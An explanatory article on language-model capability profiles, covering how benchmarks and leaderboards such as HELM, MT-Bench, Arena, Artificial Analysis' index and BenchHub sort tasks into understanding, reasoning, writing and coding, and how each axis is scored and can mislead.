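# Capability profiles of language models: understanding, reasoning, writing and coding measured separately

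## What a capability profile is and how it differs from a single score

A capability profile is a set of scores that shows how well a language model does on several kinds of task, with one score for each kind. Commonly named kinds include understanding, reasoning, writing and coding. The same model may answer questions about a contract, work through a logic puzzle, draft a short story and repair a piece of software, but not necessarily all equally well. Developers and testers often sum up a model in one number, while a profile keeps the scores separate.

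### From one question to a profile

An item is the smallest unit of an evaluation, a single question, prompt or task given to a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule may compare each answer with a key, as in a multiple-choice exam, or use somebody's preference between two answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores.

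Evaluators can group items into categories, each of which should call on one kind of ability. (A category is also called an axis when it forms one dimension of a profile.) The model's scores in all the categories, side by side, are its capability profile. An aggregate score combines them into one number, usually by averaging. Here are two invented models:

| | Understanding | Reasoning | Writing | Coding | Average |
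|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 85 | 65 | 75 |

Models A and B have the same average score, but A leads by 25 points in coding and B leads by 25 points in writing. A is therefore the better choice for a programmer, and B for a novelist. This is called a rank reversal, because each model beats the other on at least one capability.

The tie also depends on giving every axis the same weight, which suits only someone who needs all four abilities equally. Suppose the programmer counts coding as half of the total and splits the rest evenly among the other three axes. Model A then gets 80 and model B about 72. If the novelist does the same with writing, model A gets 70 and model B about 78.

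A "strength" in such a table can be absolute, meaning that a model scores higher than other models, or relative, meaning that it scores higher than its own average. Model B's 75 in reasoning is an absolute strength because model A scored 70, but it is not a relative strength because 75 is also model B's average. Comparing the two models requires only that both took the same test. Comparing one model's scores with each other requires the tests to share a common scale, which ordinary benchmarks don't. Model A's 60 in writing and 90 in coding therefore don't show that it is worse at writing than at coding.

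### What the four axes cover, and where they blur

Understanding means correctly interpreting a text, including what it states, whom a pronoun refers to and what the writer is asking for. Writing means producing text that works for a reader, such as a story, a letter or a report. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning as covering logical deduction, mathematical computation, analytical problem-solving and reasoning within fields such as science, law and ethics. It defines coding as covering writing, documenting, debugging and reviewing programs.

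Understanding, reasoning, writing and coding overlap. Zhong and colleagues use a single ability, "English", to cover both understanding and writing. A coding item usually opens with a description in ordinary language, so a model can fail it by misreading the description rather than by coding badly. An essay with a bad argument is a bad essay, even if its sentences are well written. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which classifies papers by the abilities they study, found that the most frequent pair was reasoning and the meaning side of language. They appeared together in 1,864 papers (11.7%), about two and a half times as often as expected by chance. This suggests that much of the research on either ability involves the other, though it doesn't show how models work.

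Zhong and colleagues tested models on 100 prompts for each of seven single abilities and seven pairs of abilities. One of their paired prompts asks for the ten-year trend in Tokyo's rainfall, explained step by step, which takes both web browsing and analysis. Across 17 models they obtained 58 scores on paired abilities. Of these, 38 were lower than the model's score on either ability alone, and the other 20 fell between the two but closer to the lower one. So a reader can't estimate how well a model will do on a task that needs two abilities by averaging its scores on each. Part of the drop may come from harder prompts, because each ability had its own criteria for difficulty, even though every set had the same mix of easy, medium and hard items.

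### From one average to eight categories

The early multi-task suites reported one headline number. GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) ranked models by their average score on a small set of language-understanding tasks, and MMLU (2020) did much the same with multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Test coverage was also patchy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the published results of the major models and found that Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test datasets in common in their original papers.

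HELM, a project from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, replaced the list of tasks with a grid of 16 core scenarios and seven metrics. A scenario is a task in a given domain and language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. The metrics are accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typos, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team measured 98 of the 112 combinations. By testing 30 models, they raised the average share of core scenarios on which a model had results from 17.9% to 96.0%. They gave every model the same style of prompt, because changes in prompting alone could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

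The grid showed weaknesses that a column of accuracies would not have. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-best accuracy, 72.6%, on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the team perturbed the text.

HELM's main grid was organized more by uses and desirable qualities than by abilities. Its 26 additional "targeted" scenarios were closer to today's capability profiles because they isolated skills such as linguistic understanding and reasoning, as well as risks such as disinformation.

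*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions grouped by ability. There are ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, STEM knowledge and humanities knowledge. In one writing item, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored each answer out of ten.

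MT-Bench was built to measure what users cared about and exam-style benchmarks missed. LLaMA-13B, a model with no training in conversation, scored 47.0 on MMLU. Vicuna-7B, a smaller model that MT-Bench's creators had trained further on shared chats, scored 47.1. On MT-Bench, LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 and Vicuna-7B scored 6.00.

According to LMSYS's announcement, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the categories emerged from two months of prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The announcement also compared six models on a radar chart, which has one spoke per category and shows each score as a distance from the center, so a weak category appears as a dent in the outline.

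Zheng and colleagues' paper gives the profiles of four models as win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons that each model won:

| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 61.2% | 50.9% | 39.7% | 15.1% |
| Coding | 56.3% | 55.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Reasoning | 49.3% | 32.6% | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Math | 66.1% | 63.8% | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| Extraction | 66.2% | 48.8% | 29.2% | 9.3% |
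| Roleplay | 67.9% | 60.6% | 39.2% | 15.1% |
| Humanities | 72.2% | 53.8% | 47.5% | 10.1% |
| STEM | 76.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 6.8% |

Vicuna-13B seems to be a clear example of why capability profiles are useful. It trails GPT-3.5 by about 6 points in the humanities but by about 46 in math, so a user would lose little by choosing it for history questions but a great deal by choosing it for equations.

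But the order of the four models is the same in all eight rows. There is not one rank reversal in the table, and anyone who only wanted the best model could have ignored the categories. (These four models were far apart in overall quality, which makes reversals unlikely. Closer rivals are a harder test.)

The table is also easy to misread. GPT-4's lowest win rate is in reasoning, at 49.3%, but reasoning was hardly a weakness relative to its competitors. It leads GPT-3.5 there by almost 17 points, compared with 2 in math. In coding, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have similar win rates, 56.3% and 55.0%, but LMSYS reported that GPT-4 was clearly better based on the judge's scores. Zheng and colleagues explain that both models failed some of the hard questions, which brings their win rates closer together, and that GPT-4 still wins in direct comparisons. The same ten questions can therefore show a tie or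 a clear lead, depending on the scoring method. Ten questions per category is also a very small sample.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) cut the original HELM down to capabilities and left safety to a separate benchmark. A later version, HELM Capabilities, used five newer tests, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*: MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science), IFEval (following instructions that a program can check), WildBench (real user requests) and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics). HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards will take no new evaluations. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, part of a course on training models from human feedback, describes MT-Bench as one of the standard tests of the early chatbot years and traces how evaluation has since moved toward agentic sandboxes,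 closed environments in which a model carries out a task on a computer.

In late 2026, people consult both aggregate scores and separate leaderboards. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which gives each model one number, and revised it to version 4.3 in September. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, runs separate leaderboards for overall preference, front-end development (building the visible part of a website) and agents. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site, reported that Google led the overall board in the week of November 9 to 15, while Anthropic led the agent and front-end boards. A week later, the digest still had two Google models leading overall, with 1527 and 1520 points, a gap it treats as close to a tie. It also warns that the boards record users' preferences and that scores on different boards are not comparable,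 so a reader can't simply put them side by side as a profile.

### Who uses profiles

A capability profile can help developers decide what to fix. Zhong and colleagues report that developers build separate training data for each ability and then combine it, so a low score on one ability suggests which part of the data to work on. The same paper gives a reason to look at the lowest score first. When the researchers raised a model's weaker ability, its scores on tasks that combined the two abilities rose substantially, but raising the stronger ability changed little. However, they did this by altering the model's instructions, and retraining might work differently.

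A buyer needs a model that suits a particular job at a particular price. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* offers a recommender that weighs intelligence against speed and cost, and a tool with which customers can build their own benchmark. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labels the items of 54 existing benchmarks by subject, skill and other attributes, so that a company can assemble a test that resembles its own work. In its experiments with 15 openly available models, tests built for a specific use could lead to a different choice of model than general-purpose averages would.

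Researchers who study the structure of ability care more about which scores rise and fall together than about which model scores highest. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three underlying factors explained the results better than one.

People who evaluate risk need to know how good a model is at one specific ability, and an average across abilities is nearly useless for that. A model that writes dull essays may still be very good at finding security holes, which matters to both defenders and attackers. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index in September that combines three benchmarks of how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities. Even a single domain may need separate scores for different tasks. In HELM's disinformation tests, Stanford CRFM found two models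 effective at inventing headlines to support a given claim, but results were mixed on urging people to act.

All of these users rely on the differences between categories being real. But a gap may come from a handful of items, mismatched scales or a judge's preferences, and a test may measure something other than the ability it is named after. Kearns (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves, so that a good score on a mathematics test is reported as "mathematical reasoning". A profile also adds little to the overall score if one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models. The *ADELE technical blog*, which presents a rival method of evaluation, rejects that explanation, arguing that one to three underlying abilities are inconsistent with the uneven performance that people observe.

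The other question is whether the differences matter in practice. A real gap can be too small to notice, or it can concern tasks that a given user never gives the model. A programmer who picks model A for its 25-point lead in coding is assuming that the lead would reappear on new coding test items and would also hold for the programs the job requires.

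## How tasks are sorted into categories

A 25-point lead in coding is hard to interpret without knowing which items counted as coding. Evaluators categorize tasks in four main ways: they give a whole benchmark one label, sort people's prompts as they come in, label each item inside existing benchmarks, or start from a theory of human abilities and find tests that fit it. These methods have different weaknesses, and they can put the same item in different categories.

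### One label per benchmark

The simplest method is to take existing tests and put each one under a heading. Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index this way. The index was at version 4.3 in September 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its methodology page, now describes version 5.0. It has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total:

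| Category | Test | Share of index | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Business projects that end in spreadsheets, presentations or memos |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across business applications |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real open-source software |
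| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Technical tasks at a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Research tasks at a command line |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Recalling facts without making any up |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Expert-level exam questions |

Of the four classic axes (understanding, reasoning, writing and coding), only coding is the name of a category in version 5.0. Version 4.3 had a category called "scientific reasoning", worth 20%, according to a company announcement that the newsletter The Code reposted. Version 5.0 calls this category "science". Neither version has a category for understanding or writing.

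The tests still require those abilities. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalog of the firm's tests, gives each test several skill tags. Eight of the nine tests in the index have the "reasoning" tag and make up 95% of the total. Four have the "coding" tag and make up half. Only AA-Briefcase has the "writing" tag. There is no tag for understanding, and the closest is probably "long context", which GDP.pdf has.

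Both science tests are among the four tagged as coding. Models work at a command line in Terminal-Bench-Science and use a tool that runs code to solve CritPt problems. A model that is good at physics but bad at using a terminal could get a low science score, and a reader who saw only the category name would conclude that it is bad at science. The overlap may also make science and coding scores rise and fall together, regardless of how the two abilities are related.

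A test can also get a new label when its publisher reuses it for another purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law and finance, which weight each capability by how often it comes up in that field's work. The legal index uses GDP.pdf as its "long-context" test and counts AA-Omniscience twice, as legal knowledge (30%) and as non-hallucination (15%). Its "reasoning" test is HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and the methodology doesn't mention dropping the knowledge half. The reasoning score may therefore depend as much on what a model knows as on how well it reasons.

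The tests behind a label change quickly, too. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the test weights for version 4.1 of its index in June. By version 5.0, five of the nine tests were gone, including the one with the largest weight, and revised versions had replaced most of the other four. A model's coding score can therefore drop between versions even if the model hasn't changed. Anyone who copies a profile from the index should note the version. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka does this in a gallery of model designs, which gives a four-category profile based on version 5.0 and warns readers not to calculate the official total from it.

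### Sorting users' prompts

Arena's test items are whatever prompts its users type, so it can't assign categories to a fixed set of items in advance. Its 2024 post *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* explains how it forms categories. Most start as a checklist, and a prompt belongs to the category if it meets enough of the criteria. The creative writing checklist covers originality, emotional or artistic expression, requests for a unique perspective, and writing that goes beyond factual reporting. A request for a thank-you email doesn't qualify, but a request for a humorously sarcastic one does. A math prompt has to require calculation or deduction, so finding the derivative of a given function counts but explaining what a derivative is doesn't.

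Nobody can check two million prompts by hand, so Arena uses a procedure called Label Bench:

1. Arena turns the checklist into instructions for a language model and tests them manually.
2. It draws 2,000 to 5,000 random battles (a battle is one prompt with two competing answers). One or more strong models label them, and people may check the labels. These labels serve as the answer key.
3. A smaller model labels the same battles without writing out its reasoning, which makes it faster. Arena revises the setup until the two sets of labels agree well enough.
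4. The smaller model labels every prompt in the collection.

Arena then recalculates the leaderboard using only the battles in the category.

For creative writing, the smaller model was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Arena reports that the classifier got 96.1% of all prompts right (accuracy), that 66.7% of the prompts it labeled creative were creative (precision), and that it found 96.6% of the creative prompts (recall).

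These three figures are enough to work out *p*, the share of prompts that are creative. The classifier correctly labels 0.966*p* as creative and misses 0.034*p*. A third of the prompts it labels creative are not, so there is one false alarm for every two correct labels, and false alarms make up 0.483*p*. Misses and false alarms add up to 0.517*p*, which must equal the 3.9% of prompts that the classifier gets wrong, so *p* is about 7.5%.

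Out of 1,000 prompts, about 75 are creative. The classifier finds 73 of them but also mislabels 36 others as creative, so a third of the 109 prompts in the category don't belong there. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this well because creative prompts are rare. A classifier that never labeled a prompt creative would be right 92.5% of the time.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles on creative prompts and 50% on other prompts. If a third of the battles labeled creative are misclassified, its measured win rate in creative writing will be about 57%. Such errors pull category scores toward the overall score and make real strengths look smaller. The true effect is probably milder, because the misclassified prompts are likely to be borderline cases. "Misclassified" here also means only that the classifier disagreed with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Arena cross-checked the classifier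 against labels from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gives no score against human labels.

Arena identifies coding prompts with a simple rule that checks for blocks of code, names of programming languages and commands. It checks the models' responses as well as the prompt, so the responses can affect whether a prompt counts as coding. The rule also used to include prompts that only resembled code, such as text with Markdown formatting marks. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site removed these in October 2025 and applied the new rule to old votes. A coding ranking from before that date therefore uses a larger and less accurate set of prompts.

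A category's name can also be broader than the criteria that define it. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) lists seven criteria for a hard prompt: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt must meet at least six to count as hard, and about 20% of a million prompts did. A request for an exact recipe for feeding hydroponic lettuce met six, while the opening of a short story about a man with an iPhone in the 1930s met three. A poem that calls for neither technical accuracy nor problem-solving can't count as hard, however difficult it is to write, so the category consists mostly of technical work.

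By November 2025 about a third of Arena's prompts were in the hard category. Arena then added an "expert" category, which covers 5.5% of prompts, and eight categories based on fields of work. One of these is "Writing, Literature, & Language", so Arena now has two writing categories with different boundaries. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new source, ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, and to involve more coding and instruction following. A new source of votes can change the mix of prompts in a category even if the category's definition stays the same.

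The categories also overlap. Arena explains in a post about its image categories that a message can have several tags or none. One user asked for a Python script in which each pair of lines rhymes when read aloud. Li and colleagues use this prompt as an example that meets all seven criteria for hardness, and it could plausibly count as coding and creative writing too. If so, a model that wins that battle would gain in three categories.

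### Labeling every item in a benchmark

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* sorts the individual items within existing benchmarks. Its system, BenchHub, holds about 839,000 items in ten languages and describes each one by six attributes. Three apply to the whole benchmark: the type of task (such as code generation), the answer format, and whether the model needs external tools. The other three apply to the individual item: its subject, the skill it requires, and whether it is tied to a particular culture.

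Sorting by subject gives six broad categories and 64 narrower ones, but sorting by skill gives only three: knowledge, reasoning, and value or alignment, which concerns human values. Of understanding, reasoning, writing and coding, only reasoning is listed as a skill, so users have to find coding items by task or subject. Understanding and writing items are even harder to find, although answer format helps a little because items that ask for free-form text require the model to write something.

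New benchmarks enter BenchHub in four steps. A language model first converts the benchmark to a common format, then reads its documentation and fills in the three general attributes. A small model trained for the purpose labels each item, and the system merges the result into the collection. On validation sets, the small model was right about the subject 87.1% of the time, the skill 96.7% and the cultural attribute 98.6%. (Skill is the easier job, with three options instead of dozens.)

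*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that its results are robust to labeling errors of up to 1.5%. The error rate for cultural labels is within that range, at 1.4%, but the rates for skill (3.3%) and subject (12.9%) are above it. Comparisons of models by subject therefore deserve more caution than comparisons by culture.

BenchHub reports that 65.1% of its English items fall outside the subjects that their benchmarks advertise. One researcher read each benchmark's abstract and documentation, and the full paper if necessary, and noted which subjects it was meant to cover. A second researcher did the same independently, and the two agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks. The researchers then compared these subjects with the labels on the individual items. For example, NQ-open, a set of factual questions, contained items about Indian currency and a Chinese spice powder. ToolBench, which tests the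 use of software tools, had items that required knowing old NBA rosters.

Labeling errors can't explain most of this mismatch. Even if every wrong subject label had pushed an item out of its benchmark's advertised subjects, about 52% of the items would still be outside them. But the figure is only about subject matter. An item about basketball can still test tool use well, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of items test the wrong ability. It is a better argument against labels like "science" or "law" than against labels like "reasoning".

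Benchmarks that share a purpose also differ widely in content. Questions in the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena, but more than half of MMLU and of MixEval, another general-purpose benchmark. Unlike the English version, the Korean version of MMLU consists mostly of science and technology questions (76.1%). A model's lower score on the Korean version could therefore reflect weaker Korean or weaker knowledge of science and technology.

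With item labels, an evaluator can correct for such differences by choosing items in fixed proportions. But *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* warns that people could also build custom test sets to report only flattering rankings. Yes-or-no labels are also crude, because two reasoning items may need very different amounts of reasoning. The ADELE method addresses this by rating how much of each ability an item demands.

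### Starting from a theory of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from human psychology rather than from benchmarks or user prompts, which cover only what somebody has already thought to ask. It uses Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results by looking at which scores rise and fall together. The paper divides ability into ten domains and finds tasks for each. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult.

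This approach is useful because it can expose gaps that no popular benchmark measures. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and remembering new information. No category in Artificial Analysis' index is meant to measure that ability.

The scheme is an awkward guide for choosing a model, though. Understanding and writing share a domain, coding doesn't have one, and speed has the same weight as reasoning. The theory also describes how people differ. Abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in language models, so the ten domains are only a hypothesis until someone tests them on models.

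The OECD's *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) has a similar scheme. It rates AI on nine scales, each with five levels that lead up to human ability. The scales include language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction, and physical abilities such as manipulating objects. It too groups understanding and writing under language, and has no scale for coding.

### Tasks that need two abilities

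All four methods have trouble with a task that belongs in two places. Zhong and colleagues made such tasks into categories of their own. They defined seven single abilities: English, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use, long context (working with very long texts) and Spanish. Seven abilities make 21 possible pairs, and the researchers chose seven of them after looking at which combinations were common in real users' queries:

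- coding and reasoning
- image recognition and reasoning
- tool use and coding
- tool use and reasoning
- long context and coding
- Spanish and reasoning
- Spanish and image recognition

No pair includes English, so the study can't show what happens when a model has to reason and write well at once.

The researchers divided the 14 single and paired abilities into 332 narrow types of task before any prompts were written. Annotators then picked a type at random and wrote a prompt to fit it, so no one had to guess afterward what a prompt tested. GPT-4o graded the answers, using sample answers that human experts had already rated, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 100. The average was 65.72 for single abilities and 58.67 for pairs.

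The study's "law of the weakest link" says that on tasks that need two abilities, a model's weaker ability limits its score. The law is based on 58 of the 83 paired scores, those where the model's scores on the two separate abilities were more than three points apart. With a smaller gap, neither ability is clearly weaker. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 69.31 in reasoning, 47.90 in tool use and 51.74 on tasks that needed both, which is below the average of 58.6. Claude 3 Opus scored 53.84 on tasks that combined image recognition with reasoning, lower than its separate scores for image recognition (61.76) and reasoning (66.22).

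Two of the pairs help show how much of the drop comes from harder prompts, because their prompts are direct Spanish translations of the single-ability prompts. On Spanish with reasoning, the 17 models scored an average of 1.6 points lower than on the English originals, and five scored higher. On Spanish with image recognition, the average drop was 0.6 points. Long context with coding had new prompts, and the models averaged about nine points below their score on the weaker of the two single abilities.

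So when the questions stay the same, adding a second ability lowers scores only slightly. This suggests harder prompts cause a good part of the larger drops. But it isn't conclusive, because Spanish may not have been much of an extra demand, as 15 of the 17 models were better at it than at reasoning. A fairer test would add something models find difficult, such as a very long document, while keeping the questions otherwise the same. All of the models also date from 2024, and tool use, their weakest ability then, has been a focus of development since.

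A single label can mislead when a task requires two abilities. If a model fails to fix a bug in a very large program, a profile that files the task under coding will record a coding weakness, even if the model failed because it lost track of the text. Giving the task both labels is more accurate, but then one failure lowers two scores. Separate categories for pairs of abilities avoid both problems but require many more prompts.

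The table compares the five schemes, including how each one treats the four classic axes:

| Scheme | What gets a label | Who or what assigns it | Place of the four classic axes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index | A whole benchmark | The publisher | Only coding has a category | Mixed items share one label, and the tests change between versions |
| Arena | A user's prompt | A language model, or a simple rule for coding | Coding and creative writing have categories | False matches, and a shifting mix of prompts |
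| BenchHub, from *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* | An item in an existing benchmark | A small trained model | Reasoning is a skill, and coding is a type of task | About 13% of subject labels are wrong |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A task chosen to fit a domain | Researchers, from a theory of human ability | Reasoning has a domain, understanding and writing share one, and coding has none | Human categories may not fit models |
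| Zhong and colleagues' study | A prompt written to fit a category | Human annotators | Reasoning and coding have categories, and understanding and writing share "English" | Only 7 of 21 pairs, and none with English |

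## How understanding, reasoning, coding and writing are scored

Evaluators can mark a math answer by comparing it with the correct number, but a short story has no correct version to compare it with. The scoring rules for the four axes therefore differ a good deal, and the scores mislead in different ways.

### Understanding

In the simplest reading test, the model gets a passage and a question, and a program compares its answer with a key. If the right answer can be worded in several ways, a second language model checks whether the answer matches the key in meaning. Artificial Analysis used such a checker for AA-LCR, a test with documents of up to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

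Most older tests no longer separate the best models, because these models all answer nearly every question correctly. Evaluators call such tests saturated. The models' scores differ by only a few questions, and many of the remaining errors come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key, which a better model can't fix.

Saturation is easiest to see when the same models take an easy and a hard version of one test. Terminal-Bench, the command-line coding test, has both, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores on each. (Cognition is a company that makes coding agents, and SWE-2 is its own model.)

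| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

The older version has 89 tasks, so the first and last models in that column are only about four tasks apart. On the newer version the spread is almost 38 points, and SWE-2 drops from first place to fourth. Judged by the older scores alone, these six models look about equally good.

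Evaluators often have to replace saturated tests. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes a revision of Artificial Analysis' index, from around the time of GPT-5.2, that dropped three tests and kept seven. None of those seven remains unchanged in version 5.0.

The closest thing to an understanding test in the current index is GDP.pdf, which the data company Surge AI wrote. Its 100 tasks come with 4,592 pages of real professional documents. In one task, the model reads a medical review and must say which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, are associated with mutations in a certain gene and how to tell them apart. An AI judge (a language model that grades another model's answer) checks the response against eleven written criteria, one at a time.

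Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash met ten of the eleven criteria. It correctly named the subtype, how people inherit it and its symptoms, but it also listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype, which the last criterion rules out. GDP.pdf's headline score is the all-pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every criterion, so this answer got no credit. The highest all-pass rate in Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* is 33.4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

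A model can fail a task by missing a single criterion, so the best model's score does not mean that it misunderstands two documents out of three. Surge AI scored the same answers from an older model, GPT-5.5, in two ways. GPT-5.5 met every criterion on 25% of tasks, but met about 77% of a task's criteria on average.

These two figures also give a rough idea of how the errors are distributed. The tasks have about 13 criteria each. If a model had a 77% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would produce a perfect answer only about 3% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 25% of the time, so its errors must be clustered, with some documents handled completely and others badly. The all-pass rate is more useful to someone who will forward the answer unread, and the average is more useful to someone who will check it.

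A more serious problem is that Artificial Analysis gives the judge the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the document. If a model adds a false claim that none of the criteria covers, the judge can't detect it. A model can also meet some criteria without reading the document closely. For example, much of what is known about Ehlers-Danlos syndrome is in medical textbooks, so a model that has learned this material has an advantage on that task.

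Two organizations can also get different results from the same 100 tasks. Surge AI sends each model the original PDF, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text first and adds page images for models that accept them. They also use different judges, and Artificial Analysis warns that the scores aren't directly comparable. On Surge AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest score, 35%. At least six other models, with scores as low as 30.6%, share first place with it, presumably because the differences are too small to be meaningful.

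### Reasoning

A reasoning item is a problem the model has to work out, with an answer that a grader can check. A made-up example, far easier than the real ones, is to count the ways eight people can sit around a circular table if two of them refuse to sit next to each other. There are 5,040 arrangements, and the two are neighbors in 1,440 of them, so the answer is 3,600. The grader checks only the final answer, so a model that reached 3,600 through two errors that cancel out gets full marks, while a model that reasoned perfectly until a slip in the last subtraction gets none.

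In HLE-Diamond, the expert-level exam in the index, the model has no tools and must give an explanation, an answer and its confidence in that answer. A judge model then compares the answer with the key. CritPt, the physics test, accepts numbers, formulas and short computer programs as answers. A program is harder to get right by luck because a grader can run it on several inputs.

Even very hard reasoning tests saturate. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level problems. When it launched, seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis counts only the other 40 in its index. Suppose one model solves 40% of those 40 problems, another solves 60%, and both solve the other 30. On the full set they would score about 66% and 77%. Cutting the easy problems widens the gap from 11 points to 20 and makes both models look much worse to a reader who doesn't know about the cut.

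The research group Epoch AI combines several mathematics benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record score of 170 on this index. The score is a position on Epoch's own scale, not a percentage of problems solved.

Reasoning scores mislead mainly because they also measure knowledge. In the seating problem, a person who has never seen circular arrangements has to work out that rotating everyone by one chair gives the same arrangement, while a person who learned the formula at school just applies it. The problem is worse with expert questions, which most people couldn't start without years of study.

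Artificial Analysis reports a total score for HLE-Diamond and separate scores for its reasoning and knowledge halves. The reasoning score is better for a capability profile than the total, because a model that scores 60% on reasoning and 40% on knowledge has the same total as a model with the reverse.

The exam score also depends partly on whether a model can take images. Of the 1,000 questions, 272 come with an image. Models that can't take images get only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades them on all 1,000. A text-only model that answered the other 728 questions correctly but none of the 272 would score about 73%.

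Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers. Current models write out intermediate steps, and users can adjust how much they do this with an effort setting. More steps leave more room to try a second approach or find a mistake, but they also cost money and can stop improving the score. On GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis also tags as a reasoning test, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 32.8% at medium, a difference of three attempts out of 500.

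A model can score lower at a higher effort setting. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did worse on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, at its maximum effort setting than at the next setting down. It cost an average of $44.70 per task at the maximum setting and $6.72 at high effort, two settings lower.

A score applies to a model at a particular effort setting, and published comparisons often mix settings. Anthropic's launch table compared Fable 5.2 at its second-highest effort with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. Cognition shows each model at whatever effort gave its best score. That is a fairer comparison, but a user who keeps the default setting may get worse results.

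### Coding

Unlike prose, code can be checked by running it. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks that the result is right. Early coding benchmarks used unit tests to check short functions written by the model. SWE-bench, from 2023, applied the same method to real software. Each item is a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix.

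SWE-bench Verified scores a model's solution with two sets of tests that the model never sees, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set pass before the fix and should still pass afterward, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else. A solution counts only if it passes every test in both sets.

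In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to remove bad items, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. For about a year and a half it was the standard coding score in model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting it and advised other developers to do the same.

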